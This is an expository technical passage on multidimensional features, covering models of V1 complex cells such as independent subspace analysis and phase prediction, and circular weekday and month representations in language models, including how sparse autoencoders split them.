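*A factorization model of V1 complex cells is selectively invariant* (Chuang, Yun and colleagues, 2025, conference presentation) describes a model of this kind. Each unit has two filters, and the model computes the unit's amplitude and phase iteratively. Without motion information, the model learned filter pairs about a quarter-cycle apart, which agrees with the calculation above, in which sparseness alone favours such pairs. It also learned some pairs whose phase represented transformations other than a local shift, so the more general reading of phase has some support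 from images.

Chuang and colleagues found that their units were more selective than the standard complex-cell model, even though they were insensitive to phase. Competition between units is a likely reason. An energy unit responds to anything that overlaps its two filters, whereas an inferred amplitude can fall to zero if another feature explains the same pixels better. They also found clear dependencies between the phases of different units, which a prior with uniform, independent phases does not capture.

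### Predicting the next frame

If motion makes phases advance steadily, we should be able to predict later frames of a film by continuing that advance. Fiquet (2024), in *Visual Temporal Prediction*, checked this with fixed filters on a natural image sequence. For example, when the phase was −30° in one frame and 0° in the next, the expected phase in the third was close to 30°. The approximation holds for small shifts, and for larger ones if the filter responds to a narrow range of frequencies.

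Fiquet and Simoncelli (2023), in *A polar prediction model for learning to represent visual transformations*, used the rule to learn filter pairs. Their model computes a complex coefficient z for each pair in two successive frames and predicts the next one as

ẑₜ₊₁ = δₜzₜ,  with δₜ = zₜz̄ₜ₋₁ / (|zₜ| |zₜ₋₁|)

Multiplying complex numbers adds their angles, and conjugation (the bar) reverses an angle, so δₜ is a pure rotation by the latest change in phase. Applying it leaves the amplitude unchanged. If the phase goes from 350° to 20°, the predicted next phase is 50°, whether the change is counted as 30° or −330°, because both are the same rotation. The model then rebuilds the frame from the predicted coefficients, and training adjusts the filters to reduce the squared prediction error.

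Unlike complex-valued sparse coding, this method computes its coefficients directly with filters and has no sparseness penalty. On films, it still learned pairs with similar orientation and frequency and a quarter-cycle difference in phase. The table shows its accuracy on wildlife films held out from training, measured as the peak signal-to-noise ratio. On this logarithmic scale, a gain of 3 decibels corresponds to halving the squared error.

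| Prediction method | Accuracy (decibels) | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the last frame | 26.41 | None |
| Moving blocks of pixels | 27.93 | None |
| Advancing phase, fixed filters | 28.83 | None |
| Advancing phase, learned pairs | 29.11 | 7,744 |
| Learned rule, groups of four | 29.07 | 15,776 |
| Convolutional network | 29.09 | 666,496 |
| U-net (a multi-resolution network) | 29.26 | 591,041 |

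The learned pairs reduce the squared error by 24 per cent compared with the traditional video compression method, which moves blocks of pixels. They perform nearly as well as two networks with more than 70 times as many parameters. On a second collection of films, Fiquet and Simoncelli found that the pairs did better than both networks, which had overfitted the training films.

Most of the improvement comes from advancing the phase. Fixed filters achieve about nine tenths of the gain over copying the last frame, so the result supports using amplitude and phase as coordinates more strongly than it supports learning the filters. The model with groups of four did no better than the one with pairs, although it had twice as many filters and could learn its own prediction rule.

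### When one angle is not enough

Fiquet and Simoncelli use group theory, the mathematics of transformations, to explain when pairs suffice. Two transformations commute if their order makes no difference. For example, on a patch whose opposite edges join, moving an image right and then up gives the same result as moving it up and then right. For commuting transformations of this kind, we can choose coordinates that divide into planes, so that every transformation only rotates each plane. An amplitude and a phase for each plane then describe the whole patch.

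This gives "irreducible" another meaning. A plane is irreducible under rotation because rotation leaves no single direction in it fixed. The statistical definition depends instead on whether the coordinates are independent. A circular Gaussian pair is irreducible under rotation but not statistically, because rotation mixes its coordinates even though they are independent.

The filters Fiquet and Simoncelli obtained from artificial sequences fit the theory. Shifted patches produced pairs of plane waves, and rotated patches produced pairs of circular patterns. Shifts and rotations don't commute, so no single set of pairs suits both. When the training data contained both, the model learned some filters for each but could not switch between them depending on the sequence.

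Rotations in three-dimensional space don't commute either. The possible directions of an arrow in space form a sphere. Two angles specify a direction, but a linear model needs three basis functions to contain the whole sphere. A single amplitude and phase can describe only the directions on one circle of the sphere. An ISA group of three could contain the whole sphere, but its norm would not determine where on the sphere a point lies.

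A spot in an image can move both horizontally and vertically, so its position needs two numbers. Several pairs can represent this position together, with a phase for each orientation. For other features, the choice of phase is less clear. *A Differential Model of the Complex Cell* (2020) notes that phase becomes complicated in two or more dimensions, and that a curved edge has no obvious partner a quarter-cycle away.

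An angle doesn't suit a curve with two ends either, because angles return to their starting point. If the whole range of phases has to cover the curve continuously, some points on it must have two different phases. The alternative is to use only part of the range. Suppose a feature changes steadily from pattern A to pattern B along the straight line between them, where A and B have unit length and are at right angles. The phase goes from 0° to 90°, and the other three quarters of the range go unused, although all phases are equally likely under the prior. Halfway along, the amplitude falls to 0.71 even though the feature is still fully present, so amplitude no longer measures strength alone.

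## How well the groups fit natural images and recorded neurons

Hyvärinen and Hoyer chose the size of their ISA groups in advance, and Cadieu and Olshausen gave each feature two basis functions. Later researchers learned the groups from data and compared grouped models with simpler models without groups.

### Learning the group size and the pooling weights

In 2007, Hyvärinen and Köster extended ISA by optimising the subspace size and the pooling nonlinearity. Relatively large subspaces gave the highest likelihood, considerably higher than that of a linear model without pooling. The best nonlinearity was squaring, as in the energy model. Contrast normalisation, which evens out local contrast before training, was also important for the model's performance.

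A large optimal group size doesn't necessarily mean that images contain features with many dimensions. If m Gaussian coefficients share one variance, the mean of their squares estimates it with a relative error of √(2/m), which is 71 per cent for m = 4 and 25 per cent for m = 32. A model with larger groups can therefore better predict each coefficient's likely magnitude, whether the shared variance comes from a single feature or from the contrast of the whole region.

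ISA also requires groups of equal size that don't overlap. Köster and Hyvärinen (2009), in *A Two-Layer Model of Natural Stimuli Estimated with Score Matching*, removed both restrictions by learning the pooling weights:

log p = −Σₕ √(1 + Σᵢ vₕᵢ sᵢ²) − log Z

Here sᵢ is the output of filter i, and vₕᵢ ≥ 0 is its weight in pool h. A pool can contain any number of filters, and a filter can belong to several pools. ISA and topographic ICA are special cases with particular fixed weights.

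The constant Z makes the total probability equal to 1. It depends on the filters and the weights and has no closed form, which rules out direct maximisation of the likelihood. Köster and Hyvärinen used score matching instead, which fits the slope of the log density. Z is the same for every patch, so it doesn't affect this slope. If ψᵢ is the slope along coordinate xᵢ of the patch, the method minimises the average of

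Σᵢ (½ψᵢ² + ∂ψᵢ/∂xᵢ)

For a one-dimensional Gaussian with density proportional to exp(−kx²/2), the slope of the log density is −kx, and the average that score matching minimizes is ½k²E[x²] − k. The minimum is at k = 1/E[x²], the correct value. However, score matching does not produce a likelihood to compare with that of ISA.

Köster and Hyvärinen trained 120 filters and 120 pools on 20,000 contrast-normalised patches. More than 10,000 of the 14,400 pooling weights were in the lowest bin of their histogram, so each pool had on average at most about 37 larger weights. The strongest weights in a pool belonged to filters with similar positions, orientations and frequencies but different phases. Training the filters and pools together, instead of training the pools after the filters, made the pools much less sensitive to phase. The most phase-invariant tenth of the pools became almost completely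 insensitive to phase, whereas with separate training the responses in this tenth still varied by 40 per cent.

This result is stronger evidence for phase-invariant groups than the original ISA experiment, because the algorithm could have chosen other poolings. It still depends on several modelling choices:

- **Normalisation of the weights.** The main result fixes the sum of each pool's weights. When Köster and Hyvärinen fixed the sum of squared weights instead, the pools split into two populations. One was very sparse, while the other combined more filters and was less selective for position.
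- **Sign of the weights.** With negative weights allowed and a different nonlinearity, some units computed a² − b² for two filter outputs a and b. This equals (a + b)(a − b), a product of two linear filters, and does not resemble a complex cell's response.
- **Shape of the density.** Köster and Hyvärinen found that the results depend strongly on the outer nonlinearity (the square root in the formula), and saw no principled way to choose it.

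They also contrast their pools with those of an earlier two-layer model by Karklin and Lewicki, in which about half the units combined a large fraction of all basis functions. Their own model learned smaller pools from speech recordings than from images. Some had only three filters, with similar frequencies and slightly different timing.

### Shared contrast

Coefficients can also be dependent without belonging to any particular group. If the contrast of a patch scales all its filter outputs together, the outputs can't be split into independent groups. If the outputs are Gaussian apart from this scaling, their distribution after whitening is spherically symmetric, so every set of orthonormal filters and every way of grouping them fits equally well. ISA would still return groups of four, and the norms of these groups would vary more than those of groups of Gaussian coefficients.

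Lyu and Simoncelli tested how close real images come to this case. They projected blocks of 3 by 3 to 15 by 15 filter responses onto many random directions and measured the kurtosis of each projection. If the coefficients were independent, most projections of a large block would be nearly Gaussian. An evenly weighted sum of 225 independent coefficients, each with an excess kurtosis of 12, has an excess kurtosis of only 12/225, or about 0.05. In a spherical distribution, the kurtosis is the same in every direction, however large the block.

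The image data were much closer to spherical than to independent. Their average kurtosis was similar to that of artificial spherical data and well above that of artificial independent data. But their kurtosis varied somewhat more between directions than sampling error could explain, so the distribution was not perfectly spherical.

Radial Gaussianization, Lyu and Simoncelli's nonlinear map for such data, changes only the length of the whitened vector. It finds the percentile of this length in the training data, then replaces the length with the one at the same percentile for Gaussian vectors. The table shows the effect on a group of two coefficients with the ISA density.

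| Percentile of the length | Length before | Length after |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.97 | 1.18 |
| 90th | 2.25 | 2.15 |
| 99th | 3.83 | 3.03 |

Radial Gaussianization removed nearly all the mutual information between pairs of responses less than 16 pixels apart. Whitening removed about 20 per cent at small separations, and ICA removed no more than whitening. Pairs farther apart were closer to independent, and radial Gaussianization could make them more dependent. Its advantage also shrank for larger blocks. One contrast value therefore can't describe a whole photograph, and Lyu and Simoncelli suggest independent subspaces, as in ISA, as one possible extension. But these subspaces could be separate image regions, each with its own contrast, rather than features with an orientation and a phase.

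Neurons could achieve much the same effect through divisive normalization, in which the activity of a pool of cells reduces the response of each cell:

yᵢ = xᵢ / √(b + c Σⱼ xⱼ²)

On 5 by 5 blocks from one photograph, this removed 0.17 bits of dependence per coefficient, compared with 0.26 for radial Gaussianization. Part of the difference arises because the length of **y** cannot exceed 1/√c, while a Gaussian vector can have any length. In *What is the limit of redundancy reduction with divisive normalization?*, Sinz and Bethge (2013) derived an upper bound on the redundancy that any such saturating rescaling must leave.

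### How much filters and groups add

If the distribution of whitened images were exactly spherical, learning oriented filters would not improve the model. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, measured the actual improvement by comparing ICA with random whitening, which decorrelates the pixels and then applies an arbitrary rotation. On grey patches of 7 by 7 pixels, random whitening removed 3.13 bits of redundancy per coefficient, and ICA removed another 0.08. On colour patches, the figures were 4.07 and 0.13. Learning the filters therefore accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the total reduction for grey images and 3.2 per cent for colour.

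Eichhorn and colleagues also fitted a spherical model with just two parameters, which describe the distribution of the vector's length. The table compares the models' average log-loss on new patches. A lower value means a higher likelihood.

| Model | Grey (bits per coefficient) | Colour (bits per coefficient) |
|---|---|---|
| Random whitening, independent coefficients | 1.94 | 1.95 |
| ICA | 1.85 | 1.78 |
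| Spherical model | 1.65 | 1.67 |

After whitening, ICA has 1,176 free parameters for the grey patches and 10,440 for the colour patches, yet the spherical model fits both better. In another test, Eichhorn and colleagues shuffled each ICA coefficient separately across patches, which keeps its histogram but destroys its dependence on the others. Random projections of the shuffled data were nearly Gaussian, while those of the original data had heavy tails, so the original ICA coefficients were clearly dependent.

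Some earlier studies had reported larger gains for learned filters, such as the 15 to 20 per cent improvement over traditional bases that Lewicki and Olshausen found. Eichhorn and colleagues point out that the images in that study had already been band-pass filtered, which removes much of the ordinary correlation and so makes the remaining gain look larger. They also considered whether 3 per cent of the redundancy might matter more for perception than one would expect from its size, but patches sampled from the ICA model looked no more natural than patches sampled from the random-whitening model.

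These results weaken the claim that visual cortex uses oriented filters mainly to reduce redundancy, but they concern ICA, which has no groups. Sinz, Simoncelli and Bethge, in *Hierarchical Modeling of Local Image Features through Lp-Nested Symmetric Distributions*, introduced a family of densities that includes both ISA and the spherical model. For two groups with norms e₁ and e₂, the density can depend on

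(e₁ᵖ + e₂ᵖ)^(1/p)

With p = 1 and an exponential density, this is ISA. With p = 2, the expression is the length of the whole vector, so the division into groups has no effect. In the conference abstract *A new class of distributions for natural images generalizing independent subspace analysis*, Sinz and Bethge (2009) concluded that dividing the coefficients into subspaces does not considerably improve the model. They considered whitening and contrast gain control the two most important mechanisms.

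Groups can be real even if they raise the likelihood only slightly, because most of the dependence may come from contrast. Suppose each coefficient is the product of a patch contrast c, a group scale σₖ and an independent Gaussian variable. Let c² and σₖ² be independent with mean 1 and variances C and V. The covariance of two energies is then C + V + CV within a group and C between groups. Dividing the coefficients by c reduces these covariances to V and 0. With C = 1 and V = 0.2, the energy correlations are as follows.

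| | Same group | Different groups |
|---|---|---|
| With patch contrast | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| After dividing by contrast | 0.08 | 0 |

In this example, contrast causes most of the energy correlation, but the groups are real and easier to identify once the effect of contrast is removed. In practice, c has to be estimated from the coefficients themselves, which can distort the correlations. If we rescale n coefficients so that their energies have a constant sum, the average correlation between two energies becomes −1/(n − 1). This is negligible for 160 coefficients but −0.33 for four. c should therefore be estimated from many more coefficients than one group contains, or the rescaling will also remove the group's own scale.

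Experiments on real images still find structure after contrast normalisation. Köster and Hyvärinen normalised contrast before learning their phase-invariant pools, as Hyvärinen and colleagues did when they repeated the ISA experiment on larger patches. Lyu and Simoncelli made the preliminary observation that ICA or sparse coding can still produce oriented filters from images after local radial Gaussianization, because rescaling with non-oriented filters can't remove local orientation.

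Hénaff and colleagues rebuilt a photograph of 21,600 pixels from 13,500 numbers that described the local covariances between four filters. The result looked almost identical to the original. When they used only local variances, with more filters to keep the number of measurements the same, the result was substantially worse. Dividing by contrast changes the size of a local covariance but not its shape, so it leaves much of this information intact. However, the shape varies across the image, while the groups in ISA are fixed.

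### Sparseness and slowness

An algorithm can also learn groups from films, by looking for responses that change slowly instead of responses that are sparse. Earlier studies had concluded that both principles lead to similar complex cells. *Slowness and Sparseness Have Diverging Effects on Complex Cell Learning* (Lies, Häfner and Bethge, 2014) tested this by comparing ISA with slow subspace analysis. Both methods used 60 pairs of orthonormal filters on whitened 11 by 11 pixel patches and computed the squared norm of each pair. They differed only in the objective. ISA made the norms sparse, while slow subspace analysis minimised the average squared change of the squared norm from one frame to the next.

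The sparse and slow methods both found pairs of filters with different phases, but the sparse filters were small and localised, like those of complex cells, while the slow filters were waves covering the whole patch. Slowness favours large receptive fields because a localised unit stops responding when its stimulus moves out of its receptive field. For artificial patches whose opposite edges join, slow subspace analysis recovered the Fourier basis, whose pair norms don't change when the patch shifts. On rotating patches, it learned waves that run around the centre.

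Earlier studies had overlooked this difference partly because they examined only the slowest filters, which have such low frequencies that only a few cycles fit into the patch anyway. Other models had combined slowness with sparseness. Lies and colleagues found that a suitable mixture achieved more than 80 per cent of the best possible improvement on each objective, with filters that still looked like those of ISA. Sparseness therefore mostly determines the filter shapes in such mixed models. This probably also applies to complex-valued sparse coding, which penalises both the size of the amplitudes and their changes over time.

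Lies and colleagues fixed the group size at two dimensions in both methods, so that size is not a result of either objective. They point out that this structure already builds in some invariance.

### Pooling by dimension reduction

Hosoya and Hyvärinen (2016), in *Learning Visual Spatial Pooling by Strong PCA Dimension Reduction*, pooled filter outputs without squaring them or using a group penalty. They objected to squaring because a single neuron can't respond strongly to both a large positive and a large negative input. Their method sets the negative outputs of 192 ICA filters to zero, projects the rectified outputs onto their first 24 principal components and transforms the result back to 192 values. Each value is a weighted sum of the rectified outputs and serves as a model complex cell.

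These sums combined filters with similar orientations at nearby positions. Hosoya and Hyvärinen measured their sensitivity to phase with the F1/F0 ratio, where F0 is the average response over all phases of a grating and F1 is the size of the part that rises and falls once per cycle. All the model complex cells had a ratio below 1, the usual criterion for a complex cell, but few were completely insensitive to phase. With absolute values instead of half-rectified outputs, the ratio was almost zero. Recorded complex cells aren't always completely insensitive to phase either, so the half-rectified version's remaining sensitivity is not a disadvantage.

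The method still relies on shared variance. ICA outputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so principal component analysis finds no preferred directions among them. In the shared-variance model with Gaussian z₁ and z₂, setting negative values to zero gives the outputs a covariance of var(σ)/(2π), which is positive whenever the shared scale σ varies. This kind of dependence can therefore produce pooling without squaring, although Hyvärinen and Köster had found that squaring gave the best likelihood.

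The modeller again sets the pool size, this time by choosing the number of components. Let P be the matrix that projects N outputs onto the first K components and back. The squared weights in each row of P add up to that row's diagonal entry, and the diagonal entries average K/N. If a pool gave equal weight to m filters, each weight would be 1/m, so m would be N/K on average. Keeping 48, 24 or 12 of 192 components thus corresponds to pools of about 4, 8 or 16 filters. Hosoya and Hyvärinen likewise found that the pools grew as they kept fewer components. The pools overlap, so they are closer to the neighbourhoods of topographic ICA than to the separate groups of ISA.

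### Filters recovered from recorded neurons

Spike-triggered covariance is a common way to estimate from recordings how many filters a real complex cell combines. The experimenter shows random patterns, collects those that came just before a spike, and looks for directions in which their variance differs from that of all the patterns. A cell that follows the classical energy model should have two such directions, and a cell that computes the norm of an ISA group of four should have four. If all filters contribute equally, the method identifies the subspace but not the axes within it, as in ISA.

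Lies and colleagues compared recordings from 130 cells in primary visual cortex with cells simulated by slow feature analysis, a method that finds slowly changing responses without fixing the number of filters. The simulated cells had about 80 significant filters on average, out of a possible 100, while every recorded cell had only a few. The small groups of ISA are therefore closer to real complex cells than the large groups that slowness alone produces. Rust and co-workers reported in 2005 that both simple and complex cells need more filters than the one or two in the standard models, and that many of these filters suppress the response. Neither ISA nor the energy model includes suppressive filters.

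Counts of this kind are lower bounds, because filters in large groups are hard to detect. If a cell's firing rate is proportional to the sum of m squared filter outputs and the stimulus is Gaussian noise with unit variance, the patterns that precede a spike have variance 1 + 2/m along each filter. This is 2 for a pair and 1.5 for a group of four, but only 1.06 for a group of 32, which may be indistinguishable from 1 in a short recording. The number of filters in a cell can also differ from the dimension of an image feature, since a cell may combine several features or only part of one.

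Researchers also disagree about whether simple and complex cells are separate classes. The F1/F0 ratios of recorded cells form two clusters, one on each side of 1, but Mechler and Ringach argued in 2002 that the firing threshold could produce these clusters even if the cells form a single class. Suppose that a cell's input varies with phase as a₀ + a₁ cos p, with a₀ and a₁ positive, and that the cell fires in proportion to the positive part. If a₁ is smaller than a₀, the input never becomes negative and the ratio is a₁/a₀. If a₁ is larger, the threshold cuts off part of the cycle, and the ratio rises from 1 to only 1.57 as a₁/a₀ grows from 1 to infinity. A wide, continuous range of inputs therefore produces a narrow cluster of ratios above 1. If phase sensitivity varies continuously from cell to cell, pools with unequal, learned weights describe the population better than a strict division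 into single filters and groups of equal size.

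## Multidimensional features in network activations and how single-direction dictionaries split them

Researchers can read and overwrite every number in an artificial network's activations, which they can't do in visual cortex. In 2024, Engels and colleagues did both to look for irreducible features in language models. They began with trained SAEs and searched for groups of units that together describe one feature.

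### Finding circles in trained dictionaries

If an SAE has only two directions in the plane of a two-dimensional feature, both usually have to be active to reconstruct it. If it has many, the directions crowd together, so neighbours have a high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them). Engels and colleagues searched for such crowds in three steps:

1. Cluster the SAE's output directions by cosine similarity.
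2. For each cluster, reconstruct the activations using only the cluster's units, and drop the inputs on which none of them is active.
3. Project the reconstructions onto pairs of principal components, and look for irreducible shapes by eye or with the separability and mixture indices.

About 25,000 SAE units from layer 7 of GPT-2 small were sorted into 1,000 clusters, and about 500 of these were inspected by eye. In three clusters, the reconstructions formed circles: the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order. The circles mostly appear in the second and third principal components. The first component measures intensity and sets the circle's radius, so the whole shape is closer to a cone.

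To score a cluster, Engels and colleagues averaged each index over up to four planes and multiplied the separability index by one minus the mixture index. The clusters with circles for weekdays, years and months ranked 9th, 15th and 28th of 1,000. A second scoring rule ranked weekdays 8th and years 12th, but months only 105th. It is unclear whether the other 25 clusters in the first rule's top 28 are multidimensional features that nobody can yet interpret.

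In the larger model Mistral 7B, a similar search through about 2,000 clusters found only weekdays and months. Tokens for "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and those for "winter" between December and January. Engels and colleagues could not say whether such features are rare or their method misses most of them.

### Interventions on calendar arithmetic

A circle in the activations may have no effect on the network's output. Engels and colleagues therefore gave three models questions such as which day is two days from Monday. The table shows the number of correct answers.

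| Model | Weekdays (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Expected from guessing a day or month | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so having a circle doesn't mean that a model can calculate with it.

For the other two models, Engels and colleagues changed the activation's position on the circle directly. They fitted a linear map from the first five principal components to the points (cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7)), where α is the number of the day. They then moved the activation to the point for a different day and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts, so that other traces of the original day could not affect the answer. In early layers, this shifted the models' preference towards the new answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. When they also tried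 points inside and outside the circle, the angle determined which day Mistral used.

The plane from the SAE cluster also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, the new answer's score exceeded the original's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle. When both planes were reused in layer 6, the SAE plane still gave a difference of 2.32, while the fitted circle had almost no effect.

These experiments show that two coordinates are enough to convey the day named in the prompt to the later layers, but they don't show how the model adds. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B calculates six months after August by first computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February, rather than by rotating the month circle six steps. When they transferred part of the layer-18 activation from "6+8=" to a question about months, the model tended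 to produce "February", and the reverse transfer tended to produce 14. Even when the model answered the month question incorrectly, the transfer recovered the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases.

The month circle is absent at layer 18 in the position where the model computes the sum, and reappears there only in layers 22 to 25. But Feucht and colleagues found other circles at layer 18. The model represents a sum n partly by pairs of the form

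cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)

with periods T such as 5 and 10, whether the question is about months, weekdays, hours or plain numbers. Changing these pairs changed the answers, although the intervention had to enlarge their radius tenfold, so other parts of the activation probably matter too. The result is compatible with the earlier interventions, which changed the day before the addition took place. It rules out rotation of the month circle as this model's method, but adds to the evidence for two-dimensional features.

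### A continuous ring or seven separate states

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" moves Mistral's activation slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday. This suggests that the ring represents time continuously. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) supported this reading in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They moved a model's activations along a curve through the seven days, and its output changed smoothly.

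Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, obtained the smooth result only when they moved the activation in a late layer, close to the output. When they moved it in layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, the output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. They also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps:

- **Time of day.** Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large step in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.
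- **Uncertainty.** Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved the activation inwards along one day's spoke, not around the ring.
- **Ordinary text.** Different contexts shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues removed this common shift, the activations formed seven clusters.

This is good evidence against a continuous weekday ring, but weekdays are a discrete concept, and Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous concepts such as colour.

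Separate spokes also affect whether the feature counts as irreducible. A straight line through one spoke contains about a seventh of the active inputs, and the other spokes meet it only at the centre, if at all. Under a strict reading, the feature is then a mixture of seven one-dimensional features, like the breeds of dog. If the inputs fell exactly on the corners of a regular heptagon, 2/7 of them (29 per cent) would lie in the mixture index's narrow band, slightly more than the 26 per cent that Engels and colleagues considered a likely mixture. Scatter in real activations lowers this share.

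However, we would not expect seven unrelated features to be arranged in calendar order. Mendel (2024), in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, argued that this order is more interesting than the fact that the days share a subspace.

The order may come from the statistics of text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, observed that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them. If c(i − j) is the strength of association between months i and j, and it is the same forwards and backwards, then

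Σⱼ c(i − j) cos(2πj/12) = μ cos(2πi/12)

for some number μ. The same equation holds for the sine, with the same μ. The two patterns are therefore principal components with equal variance, and together they place month j at the point (cos(2πj/12), sin(2πj/12)) on a circle. Karkada and colleagues proved that this symmetry governs the shapes in word-embedding models, and found that their predictions also match large language models.

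In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network only to compress lists of the words in a passage. The network also arranged the months in a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. It never had to do calendar arithmetic, so a circle can arise because it helps compress correlated words.

### How many single directions a feature needs

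Feature splitting is the spreading of one feature over many dictionary directions, each of which covers a slice of it. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, give two explanations for it. The first is geometric. Suppose a feature occupies d dimensions, its inputs have length t, and the dictionary may use at most k directions for each input. If k is less than d, the number of directions N needed to reconstruct every input with an error of at most ε satisfies

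N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where C does not depend on the error. If k is at least d, then d directions are enough for perfect reconstruction.

The exponent comes from a counting argument. N directions form at most about Nᵏ groups of k. Each group spans a k-dimensional subspace, and the inputs within ε of that subspace make up a share of the sphere proportional to (ε/t)^(d − k). The groups can cover the feature only if Nᵏ(ε/t)^(d − k) is at least some constant, which gives the bound.

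For a circle with one active direction, d = 2 and k = 1, so the exponent is 1. A point at angle a from the nearest direction has an error of t sin a. The angle can be at most 5.74° for an error of 10 per cent and 0.573° for an error of 1 per cent. If coefficients can be negative, each direction covers this angle on both sides of both its ends, so the number of directions needed is 360° divided by four times the angle, rounded up. SAE units have nonnegative activations, so each covers only one end.

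| Allowed error | Directions with coefficients of either sign | Directions with nonnegative coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16 | 32 |
| 1% | 158 | 315 |

If two directions can be active at once, two directions are enough to represent every point on the circle when coefficients can have either sign. If coefficients must be nonnegative, three directions at 120° to one another are enough.

The budget k matters even more in higher dimensions. For a four-dimensional feature, reducing the error tenfold multiplies the lower bound by 1,000 if k = 1, by 10 if k = 2 and by about 2.2 if k = 3.

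The bound assumes that the feature fills at least a small continuous patch of directions. Seven discrete weekdays don't, since seven directions can reconstruct them exactly with one active at a time. The limit k also applies to a single feature, whereas real SAEs limit the total number of active units. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to activations that contain several features and noise, but only if the total number of active units allowed is smaller than the dimension of the feature. An SAE with 64 active units can use two of them on a circle, so the bound doesn't imply that it must split the circle.

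### Why an L1 penalty favours extra directions

The second explanation concerns the training objective, and it applies even when the budget is large enough. Dalili and Mahdavi consider the loss

½ ‖**h** − Σ aᵢ**dᵢ**‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

for an input **h**, with the best possible coefficients for each input. The second term is an L1 penalty, the sum of absolute values from ordinary sparse coding.

Suppose a dictionary in two dimensions contains two perpendicular directions, and the input has coordinates h₁ and h₂, both larger than λ. With the penalty, the best coefficients are h₁ − λ and h₂ − λ, which leaves an error of (λ, λ). If we add the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2, the projection of the error onto it is about 1.41λ. A small coefficient δ on this direction lowers the error term by about 1.41λδ and raises the penalty by only λδ, so the loss falls even though the first two directions already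 span the plane.

For example, let λ = 1 and take an input of length 10 at 45°. With the two original directions, both coefficients are 6.07 and the loss is 1 + 12.14 = 13.14. With the diagonal alone, the coefficient is 9 and the loss is 0.5 + 9 = 9.5.

In d dimensions, the projection of the error onto a new direction is λ times the sum of the absolute values of that direction's coordinates. This sum exceeds 1 for every unit direction that isn't on an axis, so if λ is less than t/√d, adding any such direction lowers the loss on some inputs. The dictionary can leave it unused on the others. Dalili and Mahdavi also show that if the dictionary has a fixed size and contains duplicates of its basis directions, rotating a duplicate slightly lowers the average loss.

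As with the grating in ordinary sparse coding, the incentive shrinks as the dictionary grows. For inputs of length 1 spread evenly around a circle, and with λ small enough that the reconstruction error is negligible, the average penalty is 1.27λ with two evenly spaced directions, 1.05λ with four and 1.01λ with eight.

This result does not cover TopK training, which keeps a fixed number of the largest unit activations and needs no L1 penalty. TopK dictionaries can still split features when the limit on active units is tight. In an experiment on artificial data, Dalili and Mahdavi counted the units that accounted for 90 per cent of a feature's reconstruction. For 16-dimensional features, the count rose from 32 to 647 when they lowered the limit from 64 active units to 32, and reconstruction got worse. For four-dimensional features, the count stayed near 8. The counts of 32 and 8 are twice the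 feature's dimension, as we would expect if the SAE has one unit for each end of each axis.

They also found splitting in an SAE trained on Mistral 7B, in which 77 units responded to the names of months. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months provided only 28 per cent of the 77 units' total activation. To avoid such splitting, Dalili and Mahdavi propose a dictionary whose units are groups of directions.

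### When a sparse dictionary captures a manifold

Under some conditions, an ordinary dictionary can represent a multidimensional feature compactly. Bhalla and colleagues study features whose values form a manifold, meaning a smooth curve or surface such as a ring. A dictionary captures the manifold if one small, fixed group of directions reconstructs all of it. Their theorem guarantees this for a manifold in a k-dimensional subspace under three conditions:

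- The dictionary contains k directions that span the subspace.
- The absolute cosine similarity between any two directions in the dictionary is less than 1/(2k − 1).
- The reconstruction error is small.

For a ring, k = 2 and the limit is 1/3, so all directions must be more than 70.5° apart. The diagonal direction in the L1 example breaks this condition because it is only 45° from its neighbours. The two theorems are compatible because Bhalla and colleagues assume a fixed dictionary without extra directions in the plane, while Dalili and Mahdavi show that an L1 penalty rewards adding them. The capture theorem also assumes ideal coefficients, which an SAE's one-pass encoder may not find.

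If a dictionary doesn't capture a manifold, its directions can still cover it through shattering or dilution. In shattering, different units are active in different regions of the manifold, with little overlap. In dilution, many partly redundant units overlap, and no small group accounts for the whole shape. Bhalla and colleagues produced all three outcomes by training TopK SAEs on artificial mixtures of circles, spheres, helices and other shapes. Capture was best when the SAE was allowed about four active units. Allowing fewer led to shattering, and allowing more led to dilution.

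They then trained five types of SAE, including L1 and TopK versions, on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, with budgets of 64 to 256 active units. For each manifold, they selected units one at a time and measured how much of the manifold's variance the selected units explained. On average, the explained variance kept rising well after the number of selected units exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupied. The SAEs therefore diluted the manifolds, which shows that splitting in practice is not limited to SAEs trained with an L1 penalty.

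Some of this division may reflect the network's own features. Bhalla and colleagues found some units that respond to calendar years with a particular last digit and others that carry information about the decade. Feucht and colleagues found circles of period 10 in the same model, which suggests that it may represent the last digit as a separate feature. If so, the units for years would partly follow a real division instead of cutting one curve into arbitrary pieces.

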